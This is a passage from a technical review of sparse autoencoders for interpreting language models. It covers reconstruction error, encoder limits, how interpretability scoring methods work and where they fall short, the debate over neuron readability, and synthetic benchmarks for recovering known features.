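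Engels and colleagues tested whether the two parts differ by training a new autoencoder on each part of the error from one Gemma Scope autoencoder. The one trained on the linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the one trained on the nonlinear error. The linear one's latents were also about 5 percentage points more interpretable. These differences are consistent with the theory that missing features are concentrated in the linear part, but they are small. Both parts matter to the model, because adding either one back to the reconstruction reduced the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size.

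### The limits of a one-step encoder

Some of the error arises because the encoder computes the latents in a single step. A search algorithm can instead try many combinations of latents for each activation and choose the best. The amortisation gap is how much worse the encoder's answer is than the search's. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a one-step encoder must have this gap when there are more features than dimensions and two or more features can be present at once, even if the features are sparse enough for a search to recover them.

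The earlier example with three directions 120 degrees apart shows why. When the features along d₁ and d₂ were both present at strength 1, no latent fired, although the dictionary was correct. A search would find the correct strengths, (1, 1, 0), because they are the only exact answer with at most two active latents.

No other choice of encoder weights would fix this for every pair of features. Suppose weights w always give the right strength for the feature along d₁. Mixtures with the feature along d₂ require w·d₁ = 1 and w·d₂ = 0, and mixtures with the feature along d₃ also require w·d₃ = 0. The three products would then add up to 1, but they must add up to 0 because d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0.

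A wrong dictionary is a different problem from a poor search, since no search can find a direction that the dictionary lacks. To separate the two problems, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt generated data from 16 known features in 8 dimensions, with three features present at a time. They scored each method by the correlation between the true feature strengths and the recovered ones.

- **With the true dictionary supplied**, an MLP encoder scored nearly 10% higher than the one-step encoder. A search that started from the one-step encoder's answer scored highest.
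- **With the dictionary unknown**, sparse coding, which also searches during training, scored over 10% higher than the other methods. Searching only afterwards, with a dictionary that an ordinary autoencoder had learned, brought little improvement. The MLP and sparse coding also learned dictionaries about 10% closer to the true one.

A weak encoder thus seems to harm the dictionary during training in a way that a better encoder cannot repair later. This may be why replacing the encoder after training did little for Gemma 2 9B. Engels and colleagues kept the Gemma Scope dictionaries for one layer and replaced the encoder with a search at the same L0, but the unexplained variance fell by only 3% to 5%, and the nonlinear part hardly changed. They did not test how good the dictionaries would have been if trained with a better encoder.

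O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt trained with more powerful encoders on GPT-2 small, using 16,896 latents. The MLP encoder had a lower error than the one-step encoder (5.5% against 6.1%) and a lower L0 (31 against 36). Language models also predicted more accurately from written descriptions where the MLP encoder's latents fire, with a median score of 0.83 against about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. They could not explain why this difference was so large, and they compared the MLP only with a plain ReLU design, not with TopK or JumpReLU. The result counters the worry that powerful encoders produce unintelligible latents, but it doesn't resolve the concern of Bricken and colleagues that such an encoder might extract features that the language model itself cannot access.

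### Training on a single domain

If much of the linear error consists of features that did not fit in the dictionary, training on a narrower range of text should reduce that error. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU autoencoders on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. Their autoencoders explained 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope's across the range of L0 and recovered more of the loss.

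The leftover error changed as the theory predicts. It was smaller and more purely nonlinear, and a linear map could predict less of it. The latents also became more specific. Some responded to infectious mononucleosis or taste sensations, whereas Gemma Scope latents active on the same kind of text included ones for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

The medical autoencoder's results are good evidence that broad autoencoders leave out learnable content. They are weaker evidence that specialised autoencoders are a general solution, because an autoencoder trained on medical text doesn't explain what the model does with other text, and users have to know in advance which domain matters. The nonlinear error also remained with the specialised autoencoder.

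### Curved features

Features that are not single directions could explain some of that nonlinear error. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) varied one concept at a time in template sentences and plotted the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Days of the week formed a loop, and colours formed a curved surface. The model uses these shapes, since moving an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday" changed its predictions smoothly.

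How accurately an autoencoder reconstructs a circle depends on how many latents it has and how many can be active at once. The earlier dictionary of four latents, which point in two perpendicular directions and their opposites, reproduces every point exactly with at most two active. If only one can be active, seven evenly spaced latents, such as one for each day of the week, leave an average error of about 6.5% for points spread evenly around the circle. Almost none of this error is linear, because it depends on which latent is nearest. Fourteen latents reduce it to about 1.7%. Curves can therefore produce nonlinear error, but they would explain why that error stays constant as dictionaries get wider only if the wider dictionaries used their new latents for something other than curves.

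Bhalla and colleagues trained five autoencoder designs on Llama-3.1-8B and examined those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each curve, they looked for a small, fixed group of latents that could reproduce it, but found none. Reconstruction kept improving as latents were added well beyond the number that the curve's dimensions required. For calendar years, most autoencoders had some latents that tracked the last digit, firing once every ten years, and others that tracked the decade. The reconstruction preserved the curve but spread it over many partly redundant latents. Reading latents one at a time can therefore miss a concept that the reconstruction preserves.

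### Certifying a reconstruction

Since some error always remains, researchers need a way to decide when a reconstruction is good enough to stand in for the model. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derive a bound for this purpose. They first collect the pool of latents that appear on a calibration text. The model's expected loss on new text then satisfies

model's loss ≤ (loss using only the pool) + g + Δη

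Here g is the average absolute change in loss that the full reconstruction causes, η is the probability that new text needs a latent outside the pool, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. The final certificate adds a margin for sampling error, and this margin shrinks as the test sample grows.

A certificate is non-vacuous if it guarantees a lower loss than guessing uniformly among all tokens. Researchers obtained such certificates for GPT-2 small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. In Llama, later layers were much easier to certify; their reconstructions were more accurate, and the remaining layers amplified the errors less. Depth made little difference in GPT-2.

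The standard is low enough that a reconstruction could pass and still make the model much worse. A uniform guess among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens has a loss of 15.6 bits, whereas a loss of 3.0 nats is 4.3 bits. The certificate also covers only average loss, so it guarantees nothing about rare inputs or individual latents.

### Claims that something is absent

The leftover error particularly weakens the inference that a model lacks a concept because no latent represents it. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of multilingual generation, points out that manipulating latents cannot change the error, so the accuracy of the reconstruction limits what such an analysis can establish. The paper measures accuracy as 1 − ‖x − x̂‖/‖x‖. For activations centred on zero, an explained variance of 75% gives a score of only about 0.5, because the error is about half as long as the activation.

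Even a very accurate reconstruction could omit an important concept. Suppose a feature appears on one token in 1,000 and accounts for a tenth of the activation's squared length there. It contributes about 0.01% of the total variance, so an autoencoder that explains 99% could miss a hundred such features.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby describe two cases in which autoencoders missed something the model had learned. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Anthropic's autoencoder with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them. In another study, autoencoders trained on pretraining text failed to capture a chat model's refusal behaviour, while those trained on chat data succeeded. A linear probe on the original activations tests more directly whether the model lacks a concept, because those activations include everything the autoencoder discards. If the probe fails,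 the model may still represent the concept nonlinearly.

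## How interpretable the latents are, and how that is scored

An accurate reconstruction helps people understand a model only if they can tell what the latents stand for. By Bricken and colleagues' standard, researchers should be able to describe when a latent fires, in terms that hold across varied text, and how it affects later computation. The two descriptions should also agree. Most scoring methods test only the description of when a latent fires, and their results depend heavily on which passages they use.

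### Blinded human ratings

Bricken and colleagues began with the most direct method, having one author rate latents and neurons from their one-layer transformer without knowing which were which. For each one, the rater studied passages on which it fired and the output tokens it made more likely, then wrote down a guess at its meaning. The score, out of 14, was based on a rubric covering the rater's confidence in the guess, how well the passages and output tokens fitted it, and how specific it was. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis.

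The gap is very large, but a single rater, who had helped develop the method, scored the 162 latents and neurons, which came from a model with one MLP layer. The blinding was probably imperfect, since anyone who has seen a few latents may recognise the narrow sets of passages they fire on.

Later studies mostly used human raters to compare autoencoder designs. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) introduced gated autoencoders in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* and had people rate latents without telling them which design each came from. The gated latents were about as interpretable as those of ordinary ReLU autoencoders, so the gain in fidelity had not made them harder to interpret.

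### Simulating a latent from its description

A person can rate a few hundred latents, but a large autoencoder has millions. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had already automated the job for neurons in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023). Their simulation score takes three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages on which a neuron fires strongly, with the strength marked at each token, and writes a short description.
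2. A language model that sees only the description predicts how strongly the neuron fires at each token of other passages.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. It is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if they are unrelated.

GPT-4's descriptions explained more than half the variance of only 5,203 of about 307,000 GPT-2 neurons (1.7%), according to the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. Explaining half the variance requires a correlation of about 0.7.

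Cunningham and colleagues applied the same procedure to latents, using a mixture of the strongest passages and random ones. Scores varied widely even among latents with sensible descriptions. For the first five latents in the layer 1 dictionary, they were:

| GPT-4's description (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of people's names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
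| The letter "W" and words beginning with "w" | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |

A model given the description "legal terms and court case references" predicts the latent's behaviour poorly, even though the description looks like a good one. The problem could be the latent, the description or the model, and the score alone doesn't show which.

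Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 latents and the same number of directions from each of several other methods: the residual stream's own coordinates, random directions, principal components, and independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions. In the early layers, the latents scored far higher than the other directions. By layer 4 they were about level with independent component analysis, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage. One reason may be that GPT-4 sometimes misses patterns that depend on the next or previous token. Another may be that late latents are easier to describe by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not shown.

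This comparison was mainly between latents and the coordinates of the residual stream, which there was little reason to expect to be meaningful. It is often remembered as showing that latents are more interpretable than neurons. The human ratings by Bricken and colleagues were a stronger test of that claim because they compared latents with actual MLP neurons.

Simulation also gives high scores to descriptions that are too broad. Gao and colleagues discuss a case from Bills and colleagues in which the real pattern was the word "stop" at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". A description that covered every "stop" still scored well. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, explains that a simulator can mark "stop" in every context and achieve a high correlation. The random passages rarely reveal the mistake. If "stop" is one token in 10,000, five random passages of 64 tokens have only about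 a 3% chance of containing it.

### The specificity rubric

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extended autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They started with a proposed concept for a latent and had Claude 3 Opus grade how well it matched passages on which the latent fired. A passage scored 3 if the concept cleanly matched the text where the latent fired, 2 if it was only loosely related to that text or appeared near it, 1 if it was only vaguely related to the passage, and 0 if it was irrelevant.

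The study examined four latents, for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Most passages that strongly activated them scored 3 on the rubric. The researchers had chosen these latents as examples, so their scores are weak evidence about a typical latent. For this reason, the study also compared random latents with random MLP neurons from earlier layers, using both the rubric and a simulation score. The latents scored significantly higher on both.

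The rubric covers only passages on which the latent fires. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge could get full marks while failing to fire on half the mentions of the bridge, a problem that a later section examines. The researchers also checked that amplifying a latent changed Claude's behaviour in line with its description. *i am the golden gate bridge*, a commentary on the study, accepts that a latent which passes both checks probably represents something close to what its label describes.

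### Detection, fuzzing and SAEBench

Simulation takes a lot of compute because a model has to predict a number for every token. EleutherAI proposed an easier task called detection, in which a language model reads a description and a shuffled set of passages, and decides for each whole passage whether the latent fires on it. The firing passages come from across the deciles of the latent's strength, so some are weak firings. Another 20 are random passages on which the latent does not fire.

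Fuzzing, a method related to detection, tests whether the description identifies the right words, which detection does not. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, the judge sees passages with some tokens highlighted and decides whether the latent should fire on those tokens. In passages where the latent fires, the highlights mark tokens on which it fires. In the others, they mark the same proportion of tokens at random. A vague description such as "text about sport" might pass detection but do worse at fuzzing, because it doesn't identify which words in a sports report matter.

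*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (EleutherAI, 2024) used these less compute-intensive scores to test many more latents, from autoencoders for two open models. It found latents much more interpretable than neurons, even when it counted only the most active neurons on each token. A neuron usually has some small value on every token, whereas most latents are exactly zero, so without this restriction part of the gap could have come from counting faint neuron activity as firing.

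SAEBench, the shared set of tests by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), uses a version of detection. A model describes each latent from 15 passages, and a judge then uses the description to decide whether the latent fires in each of 14 others. Two of the 14 are among the passages where the latent fires most strongly, two come from a sample weighted towards strong firings, and ten are random. The score is the fraction of the 14 that the judge classifies correctly. If the latent fires in none of the random passages, a judge who always answered that it was silent would score 0.71. That judge would score only 0.50 on a test with equal numbers of firing and silent passages, so a score of 0.80 on SAEBench is less impressive than 0.80 on such a test.

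### What a high score can hide

Detection tests contain a much higher share of passages where the latent fires than ordinary text does. Suppose predictions based on a description are right for 90% of the passages where the latent fires and 90% of those where it doesn't. The description scores 0.90 on a balanced test. But if the latent fires on 0.5% of passages in ordinary text, it fires on 50 of every 10,000. The predictions correctly flag 45 of these and wrongly flag 995 of the other 9,950. The latent fires on only 45 of the 1,040 flagged passages, or about 4%.

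In general, if the latent fires on a fraction r of passages, and the description picks out a fraction t of the firing ones and f of the silent ones, then

share of picks that are real firings = tr / (tr + f(1 − r))

For a rare latent, this share depends almost entirely on f, but a balanced score barely changes with f once f is small. In the table, t is 90% and r is 0.5% throughout.

| Right on silent passages | Balanced score | Picks that are real firings |
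|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.900 | 4% |
| 99% | 0.945 | 31% |
| 99.9% | 0.950 | 82% |

The last two descriptions differ by only half a percentage point in score, even though one produces mostly wrong picks and the other mostly right ones. Twenty random passages are too few to tell them apart for any single latent, because a description that is right on 99% of passages where the latent is inactive gets all 20 right 82% of the time, compared with 98% of the time for one that is right on 99.9%.

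The first description is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a latent relates to medicine or to law, but not for someone who wants to predict from it when the latent will fire or use it to search for dangerous text.

Random silent passages also make the task too easy. If a latent fires on contract law, a typical random passage is about cooking or football, and the description "legal text" will distinguish it from the contract law passages almost perfectly. Only silent passages about criminal law or property disputes would reveal that the description is too broad. Such near misses matter more for larger dictionaries, whose latents tend to be more specific.

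In a reply on *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), a discussion page, Leo Gao of OpenAI proposed a stricter standard, under which an explanation should be necessary and sufficient for a latent to fire. "The word 'stop'" is necessary in the earlier case, because the pattern never occurs without it, but it isn't sufficient. Gao suggested judging autoencoders on this kind of explainability alongside fidelity, since improving one may worsen the other.

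Even a description that met this standard would show only that people can predict the latent's activations. In some experiments, latents from randomly initialised models score about as well as latents from trained models (discussed in a later section).

### Weak firings

Descriptions usually fit a latent's strongest firings best. Cunningham and colleagues plotted the tokens that activated one latent in Pythia-70M. At high strengths almost all were apostrophes, while the weaker firings included other punctuation. Templeton and colleagues found the same pattern with their rubric. Their Golden Gate Bridge latent was highly specific when it fired strongly, but more of its weaker firings were on passages only loosely related to the bridge.

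The choice of test passages can therefore change a latent's score even when the latent stays the same. Suppose a description fits every firing in the stronger half of a latent's range and half of the firings in the weaker half. It fits 100% of the firing passages if the test uses only the strongest, but 75% if the test samples the range evenly. SAEBench favours strong firings and EleutherAI's decile method does not, so the same latent may score higher on SAEBench.

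A latent's weak firings might be noise caused by interference between overlapping features, in which case the description should omit them. Or they might be part of a broader concept than the one described. Telling these apart requires testing whether the model uses the weak firings.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports such a test on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, known as experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each run raised the model's loss by 2.9%. The model depended more on stronger activations, which were also easier to describe precisely. This supports concentrating on strong activations, but the weak ones still matter collectively, because a small rise in loss can represent a large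 difference in training compute.

At least some weak firings in neurons have recognisable content. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, gives the example of a neuron for the Titanic that responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. If latents behave similarly, a description based only on the passages that activate a latent most strongly will often be too narrow, and one broad enough to include the weak firings may be too vague to predict any of them.

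### When a latent fires and what it does

A description of when a latent fires can be correct without explaining what the model uses it for. For example, Cunningham and colleagues studied a latent that fires on apostrophes, and found that removing it mainly made "s" less likely as the next token. The model apparently used the latent to complete words such as "let's", which fits well with its firing on apostrophes.

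One can estimate part of a latent's effect from the weights alone, without running the model on any text. A latent with decoder direction d and strength c adds cd to the residual stream. At the end of the network, a matrix U converts the stream into a score for every possible next token. If one ignores the later layers and the final rescaling of the stream, the latent changes those scores by

change in token scores = c · Ud

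If the entry of Ud for "s" is 0.8, a latent with strength 3 adds 2.4 to that token's score. The odds of "s" relative to a token whose score doesn't change then rise by a factor of e^2.4, or about 11.

Bricken and colleagues used this kind of calculation to check their descriptions. They gave Claude a description based on a latent's firings and asked it to predict whether the latent promotes particular tokens. Claude was right 74% of the time on average for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Latents therefore did better than neurons on effects as well as firings, although the margin was much smaller than in the human ratings. The calculation missed little of a latent's effect because their model had only one layer.

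In the middle of a deep model, most of a latent's effect may pass through later layers. Researchers can multiply its direction by the input weights of a later latent or neuron to see how strongly the first drives the second. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), preliminary notes from May, Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that these downstream connections predict which latents will steer a model's behaviour. But a connection in the weights shows only a possible effect, because the latent and its target may never be active on the same text.

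Researchers can also test how a latent affects later layers by altering it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced an intervention score, which measures how well a description fits the resulting change in the model's output. Using this score, researchers found explanations for some latents that firing-based methods had missed. Low scores on simulation or detection therefore don't show that a latent is meaningless.

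Neurons can have the same mismatch between input and output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's Fellows programme, describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John". It does this for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the inputs might conclude that the neuron mixes computer security with Christianity. The automated description of its firings does not mention "John".

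### Neurons after October 2026

In 2023 and 2024, latents scored higher than neurons in human ratings, on the specificity rubric, in simulation and in detection. Three publications from the autumn of 2026 argue that the neurons scored low largely because of how researchers had examined them.

Cammarata's essay opened the dispute on 15 October. Cammarata had worked on the OpenAI study that introduced the simulation score, and had accepted the view that neurons were mostly unreadable. The essay reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that count the two "poles" of each neuron separately. In many current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two terms, roughly

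activation = σ(g·x) × (u·x)

where g and u are lists of weights and σ is a function that acts as a gate. The second term can be negative, so a neuron can fire strongly in either direction, and the directions can have different meanings. About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and the essay counts 2–4% as not yet understood.

These figures cannot be compared with the 1.7% from 2023 to measure progress, because one is based on a correlation with simulated activity above a threshold and the other on a judgement about how many functions a neuron has. Cammarata also says that the share depends on how many weak activations are counted and on what is considered "one thing". For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" later detected "diy" and then "do it yourself". An auditor could call this one concept that has grown or two patterns that share a neuron.

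Defining a single job more loosely lets more neurons count as having one, but each description then predicts less about when the neuron fires. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image model Inception v1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues that it was detecting a V shape that both share. That would give both responses one explanation, but V shapes occur in many other images, and the description is sufficient only if the neuron fires on those too.

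Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published the more systematic evidence on 10 November. They grouped each neuron's firings into modes according to which neurons caused them and which later neurons they affected. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal importance. AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested in three ways.

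- **Detection.** A judge with the description predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy against random text.
- **Simulation.** The researchers removed a neuron's strong activations and substituted values predicted from its description. This undid 73% of the damage that a substitution of this kind could have undone.
- **Writing new text.** Using the descriptions, a model wrote passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

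The simulation result is more informative than an ordinary correlation because it gives more weight to errors that affect the model. Writing new text also tests whether a description is sufficient, at least for some inputs. The detection result has the weaknesses of any test against random text. If the judge was right on 95% of both firing and silent passages, and a neuron fired strongly on 0.5% of ordinary passages, the neuron would fire strongly on only about 9% of the passages the judge picked out.

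Shone and Dunlap studied neurons' outputs rather than the inputs that activate them. A neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, so they translated that vector into concepts and checked what it contributed in particular cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is consistent with the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs. For example, the neuron that promotes "John" fires on unrelated texts but makes a coherent contribution to each. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that most kept roughly the same meaning.

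None of these main results includes a comparable score for latents. Tigges and colleagues compared neurons with random directions, which can show that neurons are special but not how they compare with latents. Shone and Dunlap's question about outputs would apply equally to latents, since a latent also adds a fixed direction. The new studies also used newer models and better describers and focused on strong firings, all of which could raise latents' scores too. The 2026 evidence therefore refutes the claim that most neurons are unreadable, at least in the models tested, but it doesn't show that neurons are as interpretable as latents. Arora and colleagues compared the two directly, but they measured how few units are needed to explain a behaviour, not how well people can describe them.

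The published replies mostly question how much the neuron results explain, rather than defend autoencoders. Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far. Responding to the essay before the November studies appeared, Chris Potts of Stanford University regarded it as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings.

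*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that a theory of a model's internals should predict the model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and should be tested on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself. This applies to latents too, because their scores also come mostly from ordinary text.

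A better argument for keeping learned dictionaries is that the residual stream has no neurons, so reading the model's combined state at one layer still requires some method of choosing directions. Another is that information can be spread over many neurons even if each one is readable. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. Cammarata also leaves open how much combinations of neurons matter. Readable neurons would not disprove superposition either, because polysemanticity and superposition are separate claims.

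Autoencoders also give shorter descriptions. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, and about 1,100 would be active on each token if the layer kept the same share of activations as in the experiment of Tigges and colleagues. The Llama Scope autoencoders use about 32 latents per token. However, those latents leave roughly a third of the variance in the residual stream unexplained, while the full set of neurons reproduces its layer's MLP output exactly.

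## Whether autoencoders recover features known in advance

High scores for fidelity and interpretability do not show that the latents match the features a model uses. The most direct test is to compare the latents with features known in advance. The true features of a language model are unknown, so some researchers build artificial activations from feature directions they have chosen. Others study a model whose task determines what it has to represent, such as the positions of the pieces in a chess game.

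With artificial data, researchers know each feature's direction and every occasion on which it is present, but the activations are only as realistic as the procedure that generated them. A model whose content is known has real activations, but researchers still have to find which directions represent that content. For example, Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, gave language models sentences such as "the linguist will see the chef", so they knew the subject, verb and object in advance. They had to fit a formula to the activations to find the directions. The fits explained over 60% of the variance in every language model they tested, and the unexplained variance could reflect content they hadn't listed.

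### Scores for direction and timing

The simplest score takes each true feature and finds the latent that points most nearly the same way. If f is the feature's direction and d₁, d₂, … are the latents' decoder directions, all of length 1, then

recovery of f = the largest of f·d₁, f·d₂, …

This is the cosine similarity with the best match. It is 1 if the two directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. A similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees.

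One latent can be the best match for several features, which inflates this score. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) instead pairs features and latents one to one so that their total similarity is as high as possible, then averages the similarity over the pairs. For example, a dictionary for two perpendicular features might have one latent pointing halfway between them and another perpendicular to both. Each feature's best match has a similarity of 0.71, but the MCC is only 0.35 because one feature has to pair with the second latent, with a similarity of 0. If there are fewer latents than features, the MCC averages over only as many pairs as there are latents, so the unpaired features don't lower it.

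A latent can also point the right way and fire at the wrong times. Precision is the share of a latent's firings on which the feature is really present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a feature is present on 90 tokens, and a latent fires on 54 of those and 6 others, the latent's precision is 0.9, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.72. Unlike accuracy, F1 excludes the many tokens on which the feature is absent and the latent doesn't fire, so a feature's rarity doesn't inflate the score.

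### Random directions in 100 dimensions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as features. Each artificial activation was the sum of about 20 features on average, each scaled by a random strength close to 1. They then trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. This gave the autoencoders the right width and sparsity, which nobody can ensure for a real model.

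In the first version, all features were equally common, and TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for instance, had a latent with a similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on every activation, which leaves training fewer alternative solutions.

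The second version gave the features a long-tailed distribution like the one researchers see in language models. The most common features appeared in about 1 activation in 16, and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered 7% to 9%. Explained variance therefore did not show that TopK had found about five times as many features as any other design.

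Almost all the features they recovered were common. Matryoshka found slightly more of moderate frequency, but missed some of the most common. Because most of the missed features were rare, the number missed overstates how much content was lost. In a distribution like this, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all appearances, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. An autoencoder that learned only the common features would still describe much of a typical activation. But it would miss the rare concepts that a safety researcher might be looking for, with no indication that they were missing. The London boroughs missing from Anthropic's dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet would fit the same pattern if they are the ones that people write about least. A later section covers the theory that wider dictionaries recover ever rarer features.

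### How realistic the random directions are

Korznikov and colleagues chose 32 features per dimension because autoencoders for language models often have that many latents per dimension. But at the same ratio, random directions overlap much less in a large space than in a small one, because their overlap falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of dimensions and grows only very slowly with the number of features. The table compares their test with the same ratio in a space as large as the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. The figures are estimates for random directions, with 20 features present at strength 1.

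| | 3,200 features, 100 dimensions | 73,728 features, 2,304 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Features per dimension | 32 | 32 |
| Typical overlap with the nearest other feature | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Absent features that appear to have a strength above 1 | about 40 | none |
| Variance of a random vector that a search could explain with 20 random latents | about 90% | about 15% |

The third row comes from measuring an activation along each feature's true direction. In 100 dimensions, the 20 features present interfere so much that about 40 absent ones look stronger than a typical present one. A one-step encoder would struggle to choose the right latents even with a perfect dictionary. The last row helps explain why good reconstruction is little evidence here that an autoencoder has found the true features. When a small space has thousands of directions to choose from, a sum of 20 of them can approximate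 almost any activation.

The test is harsher on both counts than a language model with 20 active features would be. But nobody knows how many features a language model has active at once, and if 200 were present in the larger space, about 25 absent features would again appear to have a strength above 1. TopK's result with equal frequencies also shows that the task was possible, so the other designs failed there because of a flaw in the method.

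The features also appeared independently, whereas concepts in real text occur together. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that correlations could only make recovery harder. That seems likely for the designs that failed, but it doesn't cancel out the effect of the small space, so the 7% to 9% is not an estimate for real language models.

### Adding hierarchy and correlation

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger artificial model with some of the missing structure. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 present at a time. The typical overlap between nearest features is 0.15. They estimate that a billion features would overlap this much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

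Two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be present only if its parent is, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog" and "dog" implies "animal". Two children of the same parent never appear together. Weak random correlations link features across the whole set. The autoencoders have only 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that a language model always has more features than its autoencoder has latents.

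The experiment covered five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds for each setting. Matryoshka had the best MCC and the best F1, which peaked at about 0.88, despite reconstructing poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed similarly to each other, in the middle of the five. For comparison, linear probes trained with labels on the same activations reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The probes had the advantage of a threshold tuned for each feature, so some of the gap may come from the latents' thresholds rather than their directions. The probe results still show that the activations contain the information in a linear form that the autoencoders only partly extract.

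A fifth design, matching pursuit, picks one latent at a time, subtracts that latent's contribution, and chooses the next to fit what is left. It had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1, the opposite of Matryoshka. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions so that features overlapped more, the other designs explained less variance, but matching pursuit explained more even as its recovery got worse. It was apparently using accidental overlaps between directions to fit the activations without learning the features.

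This result counts against more powerful encoders, but O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt had found that such encoders learned better dictionaries from 16 features in 8 dimensions. The two studies used different encoders and different data, so an encoder that searches may help or harm depending on how it searches and how many features there are per dimension.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench with their own training settings. The table shows their results. Similarity is measured between each true feature and its best match, then averaged over the true features.

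| Design | Explained variance, L0 of 20 | Similarity, L0 of 20 | Explained variance, L0 of 100 | Similarity, L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

TopK ranks first again. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test it, but their results conflict with these on Matryoshka, which ranks first in their test and last here. Their score averages over matched pairs, and they modified Matryoshka's training to revive more dead latents. Either difference could change the ranking, so the artificial tests don't yet establish which design recovers features best. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's lead to the artificial data, because on real activations TopK did little better than partly random controls (discussed in the next section).

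The studies agree that most autoencoder designs recover features imperfectly even when every feature is a single direction. Researchers often explain the failures of autoencoders by saying that a language model's features may not be single directions, but that can't explain the failures in these tests.

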